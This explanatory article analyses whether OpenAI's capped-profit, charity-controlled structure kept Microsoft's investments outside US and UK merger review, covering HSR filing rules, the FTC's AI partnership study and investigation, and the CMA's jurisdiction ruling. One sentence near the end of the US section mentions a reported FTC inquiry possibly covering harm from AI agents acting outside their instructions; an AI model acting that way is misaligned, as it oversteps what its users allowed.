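# Did OpenAI's nonprofit structure let the Microsoft deal escape merger review?

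## The claim, the deal and OpenAI's legal structure

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. Microsoft became the largest investor and put in more than $13 billion over the next five years. Big technology companies often fund AI start-ups this way. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025), they supplied two-thirds of the money that such start-ups raised in 2023.

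Competition authorities examine these deals under merger control, the law that lets them investigate, and block or undo, one company's acquisition of another or of influence over it. Authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the European Union all took some interest in Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, but none carried out a full merger assessment. A common explanation is that OpenAI's legal form put the deal outside merger law. A charity controlled the business and investors could earn only a limited return, so, the argument goes, Microsoft never acquired anything that the law covers.

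### Where the claim comes from

On 8 December 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said it was gathering information on the partnership. Bloomberg reported the same day that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US federal competition authorities, was also making preliminary inquiries. That report is the earliest clear source for the nonprofit explanation. Bloomberg Law published a short version as *FTC Makes Preliminary Antitrust Queries Into Microsoft-OpenAI* (2023). Fortune published a longer version by Bass and Nylen (2023), *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder*, and the Los Angeles Times ran the same text as *Microsoft's answer to OpenAI inquiry*.

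Both versions cited an unnamed person to explain why Microsoft had not reported its investment to the FTC. The person said it did not amount to control of OpenAI under US law. Both versions then added, without separate attribution, that OpenAI is a nonprofit "and acquisitions of non-corporate entities aren't reported under US merger law", whatever their value.

The suspicion had already surfaced in February, when Zhu (2023) remarked on the deal's unusual structure in *Unique OpenAI Deal May Circumvent Antitrust Scrutiny*. In November, Fortune (2023) argued that regulators had nothing to look at because Microsoft held only a minority stake in the profit-making subsidiary. That argument is about the size of the stake and would apply to any company.

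Bloomberg's sentence conflates two legal categories. A nonprofit has no owners to whom it can pay profits. A non-corporate entity, under US merger rules, is a partnership or limited liability company that does not issue voting shares. OpenAI, Inc., the charity, is a nonprofit corporation, while the business beneath it that took Microsoft's money was for-profit and non-corporate. Any effect that a rule on non-corporate entities had for Microsoft therefore came from that business's legal form, not from the charity's nonprofit status.

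The distinction got lost as other outlets repeated the claim. Wccftech's *More Trouble Brews For Microsoft As FTC Allegedly Starts Inquiring Into OpenAI* said that OpenAI's nonprofit status "removes the requirement for acquirers to report any deals". The Financial Times's *How Microsoft's multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*, reposted by Today in the Markets, was more careful. It said that transactions with nonprofits are "often exempt" from US notification and that this "may have helped to shield" the investment. Nover's *Governments sniff around Microsoft's OpenAI deal* later made the claim about control, saying that Microsoft lacked it because OpenAI was "technically run as a nonprofit".

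Nover attributed that argument to Microsoft, but the company's public statement was about ownership rather than OpenAI's charitable status. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Microsoft "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and had only a right to a share of profit distributions. At about the same time, OpenAI changed its website's description of Microsoft from a minority owner to the holder of a "minority economic interest", as Windows Central's *OpenAI sneaks out website update, no longer lists Microsoft as minority owner* reported. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the new wording was a clarification and that the underlying agreement had not changed. Microsoft had a right to up to 49 per cent of one subsidiary's profits, which earlier press reports had described as a 49 per cent stake.

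Some lawyers explained the lack of a merger review without citing OpenAI's nonprofit structure. Luis Blanquez of the law firm Bona Law told Legal Dive in 2024 that big technology companies were avoiding US merger filings by signing agreements with AI start-ups they might once have bought.

### The three questions that merger law asks

"Escaping merger review" can mean at least three things, because merger law asks three separate questions about a deal.

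One question is whether the companies had to report the deal to an authority before closing it. If not, they avoided a filing and a wait, but the deal can still be unlawful. Mitch Stoltz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this point to Nover about the United States, where the antitrust statutes also cover buying any amount of capital in a competitor if the purchase may substantially lessen competition.

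Another is jurisdiction, the authority's legal power to review the deal. It usually depends on how much power the buyer has gained over the target. In the UK, the buyer must have gained at least material influence, the ability to materially influence the target's policy. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two companies together must have a large enough share of some UK market. A European Commission spokesperson told Bass and Nylen that a deal must bring a lasting change of control for the Commission to have jurisdiction.

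An authority considers whether a deal harms competition only after it establishes jurisdiction. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) never reached that question in this case. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction, and added that this "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

Bloomberg's sentence is only about notification in one country. The popular version of the claim extends it to jurisdiction and harm, and to Europe.

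### OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2025

The charity, OpenAI, Inc., which the CMA calls OpenAI Nonprofit, stood at the top. It wholly owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC. "GP" stands for "general partner", the member of a partnership that runs it. The managing company ran the capped-profit company, which employed most of the staff, developed the models and took in the investors' money.

In March 2019 the capped-profit company was a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, whose investors and employees shared in the profits as limited partners and left management to the general partner. In 2023 OpenAI re-established it as a limited liability company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, under a new parent, OpenAI Global, LLC. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, OpenAI GP LLC still controlled strategy, management and daily operations under the 2023 agreement. Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI's Corporate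 Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, describes another layer, a holding company that pooled the interests of the charity, the employees and other investors and held the majority of OpenAI Global. Microsoft held a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global. This structure lasted until a restructuring in October 2025.

On paper, limits on directors with financial stakes gave the charity's control some force. When OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership, it said that only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake at a time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions on payouts.

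"Capped-profit" means that each investor's return is limited to an agreed multiple of its investment. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million with a cap of 20 times, so it can receive at most $200 million. If its share of the profits comes to $500 million, it keeps $200 million and the other $300 million goes to OpenAI Nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for its first round of investors at 100 times, so the same $10 million could have returned $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from that stake.

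With multiples this high, the cap may never have mattered much to Microsoft. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in a July 2019 email that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing to OpenAI. GeekWire, a technology news site, found the email among the exhibits in Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which came up at the trial in May 2026, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion invested, about seven times the outlay. GeekWire reported that a footnote added 20 per cent a year from 2025, enough to roughly double the figure in four years.

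A cap also limits only money. It has no bearing on who decides what the company does, and for that the contracts matter more.

### What Microsoft paid and what it received

Microsoft invested in four steps. The dates and most of the amounts come from the Competition and Markets Authority, which blacked out the figures for 2021 and 2024. GeekWire found the 2021 figure in the court documents.

| Date | Amount | Agreements |
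|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | First development agreement and limited partnership agreement |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | New versions of both |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | New development agreement; a limited liability company agreement in place of the partnership |
| October 2024 | Not public | Microsoft joined a funding round with other investors |

Microsoft got little formal say over the business in return. The 2023 agreement limited investors' votes to the usual protections for a financial investor, and it gave Microsoft no right to appoint a director to the capped-profit company, the managing company or OpenAI Nonprofit. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did so, and the 2023 agreements dropped the provision.

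Microsoft had something close to a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, though it could not order OpenAI to build anything. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire describes, "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of it. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" but that its approval rights covered turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

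The commercial terms tied the companies together more tightly. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. It had to build a series of supercomputers, which OpenAI had to buy, and OpenAI had to host all its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In January 2025 the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusivity over most new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, but Microsoft kept exclusivity over the interface through which outside developers use OpenAI's models.

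Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, alongside OpenAI's own rights. The main exception was artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when such a system had been achieved. Each company received a share of the other's revenue from the technology. At first only Microsoft could commercialise the partnership's results, but the 2021 agreements allowed OpenAI to do so too, to a limited extent. OpenAI chose throughout which models to develop.

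The exception for general intelligence reflects the charity's mission, but a start-up with ordinary shareholders could have signed all the other computing and licensing terms.

### Did the companies choose the structure to avoid review?

OpenAI announced the capped-profit company on 11 March 2019, four months before Microsoft invested, and named Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures among its investors. The timing does not prove that OpenAI created the company without Microsoft in mind, because Microsoft had known of OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm since at least March 2018, when its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues about them. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiaries to facilitate Microsoft's investment. Even if that is right, it does not show that OpenAI was trying to avoid merger review.

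OpenAI's stated reason in 2019 was that it expected to spend billions on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise capital and still serve its mission. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and other backers wanted a return and would not donate billions. OpenAI's own timeline of its dispute with Musk traces the for-profit plans back to 2017. OpenAI has reasons to tell its history that way during a lawsuit, but the 2019 announcement predates both the lawsuit and the regulators' inquiries.

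Press accounts of Musk v. OpenAI report no evidence of another motive, though the case was a likely place for it to surface because Microsoft was a defendant and had to hand over internal emails. GeekWire went through more than 200 documents and found that Microsoft was worried about Google's lead in AI and wanted exclusive cloud business and a licence to the technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified about the risk of depending on OpenAI and the need to secure access to its intellectual property. GeekWire's report of his testimony does not mention merger review.

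This is fairly weak evidence that the motive was absent, because Musk's side picked the exhibits to support a claim of breach of charitable trust, which had little to do with merger filings. The verdict doesn't show whether the motive existed either. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It also did not decide the separate question of Microsoft's part in the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

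The original Bloomberg story contains the closest thing to a sign of regulatory caution. After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft's executives debated whether to take a place on the board. Bass and Nylen reported that some feared even an observer's seat might draw regulators' attention. Microsoft took the observer's seat anyway. Its executives were clearly thinking about competition authorities by then, but the capped-profit structure was already more than four years old.

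## United States: why no merger filing was made, and what the FTC did

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires companies to report large US deals to the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then wait before closing while the agencies decide whether to go to court. Companies judge for themselves whether a deal needs a filing, and Microsoft judged that its investment in OpenAI did not. It was probably right, on the terms the Financial Times reported, because it bought less than half of a business that issued no voting shares. OpenAI's charitable status did not affect whether a filing was required.

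### Which deals need a filing

The Act's basic size threshold is $50 million, which the FTC adjusts each year, and every Microsoft investment whose amount is public was far above it.

Whether a deal needs an HSR filing depends partly on what the buyer gets, because the HSR Act applies to purchases of voting securities and of assets. A company that buys voting shares above the threshold generally has to file even if it takes only a minority of them. FTC staff long took the view that an interest in a partnership or limited liability company was neither a voting security nor an asset. They therefore asked for a filing only when someone bought the whole business, so a buyer could take 99 per cent of a partnership without filing.

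The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005) closed that gap by requiring a filing at the point where the buyer gains control. Three rules do the work:

- Under rule 801.1(b), a person controls a non-corporate entity by having a right to 50 per cent or more of its profits, or to 50 per cent or more of its assets if it dissolves.
- Under rule 801.2(f), a person who gains control by buying interests in an existing entity counts as acquiring all its assets, and so has to file if the deal is large enough and no exemption applies.
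- Rule 801.50 applies the same control test to newly formed entities.

In an FTC example close to Microsoft's position, two companies form a partnership, and the one that contributes $98 million in cash for a 49 per cent interest does not have to file. In the next example, the new business is a corporation, and an investor with 40 per cent of the voting shares may have to file, because the Act can apply to a purchase of voting shares even if the buyer does not gain control.

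Shaffer (2022) stated the rule most plainly in an FTC staff email of 9 December 2022, *Acquisition of interest in non-corporate entity which would not confer control*. Replying to a general question that named no company, Shaffer wrote that if the buyer does not acquire control, "there is no filing, regardless of the size of the transaction".

The test for control here is purely financial. Several lawyers who commented on the draft rules asked the FTC to look instead at who runs the business, as it does with corporations. The FTC refused because the governance of limited liability companies varies too much for such a test to work. It also refused to exempt non-voting interests.

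The charity's power over OpenAI's management did not affect whether Microsoft had to file. With a right to half the profits, Microsoft would have controlled the capped-profit company for HSR purposes, even though the charity made every decision and Microsoft had no vote.

### How the rules treat nonprofits

The HSR rules have no general exemption for nonprofits. Under Rule 801.1(b), a person controls a not-for-profit corporation if they have the contractual power to appoint half or more of its directors. Anyone who gains that power over an existing nonprofit that has no voting shares is treated as acquiring all its assets. The FTC gives the example of a company that becomes the sole member of a nonprofit and can choose its whole board.

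The right to name half of OpenAI Nonprofit's board could by itself have required Microsoft to make a merger filing, but Microsoft never had the right to name more than one director.

The 2005 rules do exempt the formation of a new nonprofit entity, but Microsoft was putting money into an existing for-profit one.

The wider merger law applies to charities too, including nonprofit hospitals. Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a nonprofit hospital group in Illinois, merged with the nonprofit Highland Park Hospital in 2000. The FTC challenged the merger in 2004 and ruled it unlawful in 2007.

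### Microsoft's share and the 50 per cent line

Press accounts of Microsoft's profit share differ. Some put it at almost half of OpenAI's returns, which fits the Financial Times's figure of up to 49 per cent. Others put it at 75 per cent until Microsoft recovers its investment and 49 per cent afterwards.

A flat 49 per cent share is just below the threshold, so Microsoft would have had nothing to file unless it also had a right to half the assets on dissolution. If the 75 per cent share counts instead, Microsoft gained control and needed either a filing or an exemption.

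Whether Microsoft's profit share counts depends on how the FTC treats a share that changes over time. The FTC addressed this in 2005, after commenters asked about profit formulas that depend on future events. The reported arrangement, 75 percent until Microsoft is repaid and 49 percent afterward, looks like such a formula, since nobody could know in 2023 when OpenAI would have earned enough to repay Microsoft. Microsoft's share also falls to zero once its profits reach the cap.

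The FTC's method is to use whichever right is fixed. If both vary, the companies imagine that the entity dissolves on the day of the deal, and work out who would get what. Applied to the reported figures, it gives these results:

| Microsoft's rights | What decides control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 49% of profits, fixed; under 50% of assets | Both shares | No control, no filing |
| 75% then 49% of profits; fixed share of assets under 50% | Share of assets | No control, no filing |
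| 75% then 49% of profits; fixed share of assets of 50% or more | Share of assets | Control; filing unless exempt |
| Both shares vary | Payout in an imagined dissolution | Depends on who is paid first |

In the last case, the investor may or may not have control. Suppose a company has $4 billion in assets and no debts, and an investor has first claim on $3 billion of it. On dissolution the investor would get 75 per cent, so it has control. If earlier investors were entitled to $2.5 billion first, the new investor would get the remaining $1.5 billion, or 37.5 per cent, and would not have control. The FTC conceded that the method was imperfect and might produce anomalies.

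Published accounts of the Microsoft agreements do not give the dissolution terms, so outsiders cannot calculate Microsoft's share of the assets on dissolution. In 2019, Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of the limited partners' money. If the partnership agreement returned investors' capital first, Microsoft might have met the threshold for control from the start. But a buyer need not file for even a controlling interest in a business that holds little except cash, and OpenAI's for-profit arm was then only a few months old.

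Microsoft might also have been exempt under Rule 802.65, which covers investors who take control of a non-corporate entity only temporarily. The investor must contribute only cash, must do so to provide financing, and must lose control once it has received its preferred return. A share that drops from 75 to 49 per cent on repayment fits the last condition very well. The other two are harder to meet, because Microsoft also obtained a technology licence and exclusive cloud business, and the FTC could have argued that the deal was more than financing. The FTC had originally proposed a further condition, that the investor must not compete with the business, but dropped it because the rules did not define "competitor".

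The case for not filing is strong if Microsoft had a flat 49 per cent share but uncertain if its share started at 75 per cent. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based partly on the companies' confidential documents, says the staff knew of no public disclosure of the nature of Microsoft's ownership.

The nonprofit structure may have had an indirect effect. Start-ups that raise venture capital are usually corporations, and a buyer of more than $1 billion of voting shares in one would normally have to file. OpenAI's wish to put its charitable mission first helps explain why Microsoft was buying non-corporate interests instead (it received shares in October 2025). But any for-profit company can take the same legal form and get the same treatment, and a charity that sold voting shares in a corporate subsidiary would get no exemption.

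### Deals designed to avoid a filing

Shaffer ended her email with a warning about rule 801.90, which bars companies from structuring a deal to avoid an HSR filing. If they do, the FTC disregards that structure and applies the filing rules to the substance of the transaction.

The rule against avoidance depends on purpose, so choosing a limited liability company for tax or governance reasons is not avoidance, even if it also removes the need to file. The public evidence points to fundraising as OpenAI's motive. Even with better evidence, the FTC would also have to show that the deal was in substance something that needed a filing, such as a purchase of voting shares. That would be difficult because Microsoft had no vote for directors.

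Unreported deals are common among large technology companies. The FTC staff report cites a 2021 FTC study of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. Over roughly a decade, the five companies completed 616 deals that they did not have to report under the HSR Act. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but needed no filing for some other reason. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said at the time that the agency should look for loopholes it might have created.

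### Section 7 of the Clayton Act

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The FTC and the Justice Department can sue under it whether or not the companies filed, and before or after the deal closes.

The antitrust agencies can also challenge minority stakes, even decades after the purchase. In *United States v. du Pont* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23 per cent stake in General Motors, which it had bought about thirty years before the government sued. Du Pont sold paint and fabrics to General Motors, and the Court was concerned that the stake had helped it win that business. Microsoft likewise invested in OpenAI and sold it computing power. The ruling means that holding less than half of a company is no defence, although the similarity between the cases doesn't prove that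 Microsoft's investment harmed competition.

Section 7 refers to "stock or other share capital" and to assets, so it is less obvious from the text whether it covers an interest in a limited liability company. The government has used it against such interests. In *United States v. Dairy Farmers of America* (2005), the Justice Department challenged a dairy cooperative's part-ownership of Southern Belle Dairy, a limited liability company. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead and held that a partial owner could harm competition even without control. Microsoft could still have argued that the wording excludes such interests, but relying on that argument would have been unwise.

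The FTC therefore had the legal power to challenge the OpenAI deal from 2019 onwards, but it had no HSR filing, which would have given it the documents and a waiting period before any money changed hands. It would also have had to prove probable harm to competition. Neither US agency has brought a Section 7 case against the investment.

### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

The FTC obtained many of the documents another way. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business even when it has no specific law-enforcement purpose. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Khan said the FTC wanted to know whether the partnerships let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (Fortune, 2024). The study was formally research, but the FTC can use what it learns to open an investigation,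 as another Fortune article (2024) pointed out.

The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the FTC published the staff report on 17 January 2025. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Staff removed names from much of the confidential material, so many findings apply to "at least one" partnership and may not concern Microsoft.

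FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity and rights to a share of revenue. They cited press reports that Microsoft's profits from OpenAI were capped at $92 billion. Internal documents showed that at least some of the companies saw a full takeover of the AI developer as a possibility, while others were less interested.

The findings on influence are more mixed. At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought such rights might give the investor influence, but found that the companies had used them to varying degrees. They noted that Microsoft had given up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 but would keep receiving information from the company, and that one person, the investor Reid Hoffman, had sat on both companies' boards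 at the same time for more than three years.

Some of the commercial terms restricted the developer more than the governance rights did. In at least one partnership, the developer's own service could not offer a new model before the partner's cloud did, or offer customers a substantially better version of it.

The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. According to public reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, and OpenAI committed to spend unspecified "billions" with Microsoft. FTC staff called this "circular spending" and thought it might reduce the investor's risk. One cloud company had reasoned internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

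None of this amounts to a merger review. According to its cover, the report "does not reflect any assessment as to whether anyone has engaged in illegal ...", and staff wrote that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. Its fifth section lists possible competition problems to watch but reaches no conclusion on any of them. They include rivals' access to computing power and engineers, the cost to developers of changing cloud provider, and the cloud companies' access to sensitive information.

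Both Republican commissioners objected to the report's fifth section. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish the report but dissented from that section as speculation. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that the FTC must make sure that large technology companies do not control AI developers to blunt competition from them. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection to the section, though she thought the report left "no doubt" about how much the three big companies were shaping AI markets.

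### The antitrust investigation of Microsoft

By then the FTC had also opened a law-enforcement investigation of Microsoft. Fortune (2024) reported in November that the agency had sent the company an information demand hundreds of pages long, after more than a year of informal interviews with Microsoft's competitors and business partners. The investigation covers cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI.

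The FTC's investigation of Microsoft covers the OpenAI deal. According to Holmes, in *Microsoft's AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe*, officials asked Microsoft's rivals about its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that about a third of the questions in the demand to Microsoft were about AI. These questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor.

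A merger review would cover that too, but the FTC is reportedly investigating monopolisation, meaning whether Microsoft illegally dominates parts of the business computing market. Most of the questions concern Microsoft's licensing practices. The FTC is not known to be examining whether Microsoft should have made a merger filing in 2019, 2021 or 2023.

The investigation continued under the new administration. Ferguson became chair in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported in March that he and his new head of competition had taken it over. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the FTC had recently sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors and had made no final decision. Later that year, *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (Feiner) still described the investigation as a threat to the company.

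A newer, separate FTC inquiry into AI companies concerns consumer protection, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is not among its reported subjects. Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, cited a New York Times report of 30 September that the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive practices at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI providers. The inquiry will probably also cover harm to consumers from AI agents that act outside their instructions.

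## United Kingdom: the CMA's inquiry and why it ended

Companies do not have to notify mergers in the UK, so a filing exemption cannot explain the outcome there. The CMA can open a case itself if it has jurisdiction. In March 2025 it closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI because it decided that it lacked jurisdiction. But it also found that Microsoft had held a reviewable level of influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the nonprofit structure had not kept Microsoft below that threshold.

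### Which deals the CMA can review

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can send a completed deal for in-depth investigation only if the deal is a "relevant merger situation". As the Competition and Markets Authority explained in its OpenAI decision, that requires three things:

- Two enterprises cease to be distinct, meaning that they come under common ownership or control.
- The target's UK turnover is above a threshold, or the two companies together have at least a 25 per cent share of the supply of some product or service.
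- The CMA refers the deal within four months of its completion or, if later, of the material facts becoming known.

A newer "hybrid" test, which the law firm Macfarlanes mentions in *Refining the UK competition regime*, offers another way to meet the size condition.

Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, which can come from a right to veto proposals. The next is de facto control, where the buyer can determine the target's policy without a majority of votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which means outright legal control. "Policy" here means how the target behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims.

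When an investor gains a higher level of control over a company, that counts as a new merger. Suppose an investor can block some of a company's plans and the CMA misses the deadline to review its stake. If the investor later gains the power to dictate those plans, the CMA can review that increase in control.

There is no clear line between material influence and de facto control. The CMA looks at commercial reality rather than legal form, so supply contracts and loans can count as well as votes and board seats. For AI developers, it asks whether commitments to buy computing power or agreements to distribute models have made the developer dependent on its partner. A business is still subject to this test if a charity sits at the top of its structure, and the CMA took one sentence to find that OpenAI was an enterprise.

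### Material influence since 2019

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI's policy since its first investment. It cited the size of the investment, Microsoft's role in supplying computing power and the close ties between the companies. Microsoft acknowledged this influence in May 2024, five months after its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it owned no part of OpenAI. The two statements can both be true because UK law does not require ownership for material influence.

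The admission did Microsoft little harm because it was too late for the CMA to act on it. OpenAI announced the partnership in July 2019. If that announcement disclosed the material facts, the CMA's four-month deadline passed in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

The CMA had twice declined to investigate the partnership. In 2019 its mergers intelligence staff, who look for deals worth examining, decided against it because the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI. They declined again, reasoning that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new terms did not change that.

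An inquiry in 2019 might have failed anyway. OpenAI had no UK sales, so it could hardly have met the turnover test, and the CMA would instead have needed to find some product or service in which the two companies had a large enough combined share. The CMA would have faced the same difficulty with any start-up that had no UK customers, whether or not a charity controlled it.

By the end of 2023, the CMA could therefore review the partnership only if Microsoft had moved up to de facto control.

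### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The events of November 2023 gave the CMA a reason to suspect such a move. On 17 November the board of OpenAI Nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement.

On the evening of 19 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI research lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft confirmed on the morning of 21 November that it would hire any who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced Altman's return. Two independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, agreed to leave the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers were to join.

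The CMA thought there was a reasonable chance that Microsoft had gained control over OpenAI's commercial policy. After reviewing the companies' internal documents, it called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

The CMA found that the board's reasons for dismissing Altman were unrelated to Microsoft. After the dismissal, Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other senior staff, and only one Microsoft executive had direct contact with a director of the charity. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition and threatened to resign. Microsoft influenced the choice of the new board only indirectly, through Altman, and the CMA did not think its role was decisive.

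The episode is ambiguous evidence of the charity's independence. Its directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and they did so without consulting Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion but had no vote on the board. Four days later, they reversed the decision under pressure from Microsoft and the staff.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI initially told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. It said it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. The published summary of this argument does not mention OpenAI's charitable status.

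In September 2024 OpenAI changed its account, telling the CMA about Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs to OpenAI's business and giving examples of how Microsoft had used that position as leverage. The CMA redacted the names of the inputs. By then OpenAI had its own reasons to complain, because it was planning a restructuring and its computing terms with Microsoft were changing. A regulator's interest might have helped it get better terms. But the CMA did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone, because it also had Microsoft's internal documents.

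### Investment and governance

The CMA considered three possible sources of control: Microsoft's investment and governance rights, its supply of computing power, and its rights over OpenAI's technology. Many of the examples are blacked out at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot judge how strong they are.

Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI than its modest formal rights gave it. The CMA found that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior management and had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy.

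The CMA also saw limits to that influence. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on the charity's board in July 2024, seven months after gaining the right to it. By January 2025 the board had grown from four members to ten, and Altman was the only OpenAI executive on it. OpenAI had also become less dependent on Microsoft's money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft and other investors, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a large credit line from a group of banks.

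### Computing power

According to the CMA, Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it controlled OpenAI's computing supply. OpenAI's demand for computing power was growing rapidly, and for years it could buy only from Microsoft. One Microsoft practice, whose details the CMA redacted, had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used rival clouds.

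The companies loosened this arrangement while the inquiry was under way. On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced three changes:

- OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy computing power from Azure.
- Microsoft's right of first refusal replaced its exclusivity over most new capacity, so OpenAI could buy from others whatever Microsoft did not supply.
- OpenAI could build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and for training models. This allowed it to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to invest an initial $100 billion.

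The CMA noted "important limitations" on OpenAI's new freedom and still thought Microsoft could use its supply of computing power to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI. But it gave the changes particular weight in its overall conclusion because they reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft.

The CMA's decision leaves open how it would have judged the earlier terms. It wrote that Microsoft does not "currently" control OpenAI's policy and that the regulator lacked jurisdiction over the partnership "in its current form". Macfarlanes's *Open and shut?* suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the inquiry, while the CMA linked the new computing terms to OpenAI's demand for capacity. Both explanations could be right, and the published evidence does not settle which is.

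### Intellectual property and commercial deals

Microsoft also had influence over OpenAI through its exclusive licence and restrictions on how OpenAI could commercialise its technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's public interface.

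Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was more independent. Apple approached OpenAI in the first half of 2023 about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content to let OpenAI make the deal. Microsoft also told the CMA that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for businesses, to compete directly for Microsoft's own customers. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would work with files stored on Google Drive as well as on Microsoft's OneDrive, which Microsoft said OpenAI had decided independently.

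These examples bear directly on the legal test, although Microsoft had an obvious interest in supplying them. A company with de facto control can determine the target's policy, and would be unlikely to let the target court the company's customers or help its competitors. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not control. At this stage, the CMA needed only to believe that it "may be the case" that a relevant merger situation existed, and the evidence did not meet even that standard.

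### How much the nonprofit counted

The CMA mentioned the charity's control of management mainly when describing the partnership. When it assessed Microsoft's governance rights, it observed that Microsoft had no board representation at OpenAI, the managing company or the charity. It also thought that the charity's larger board might oversee decisions more closely.

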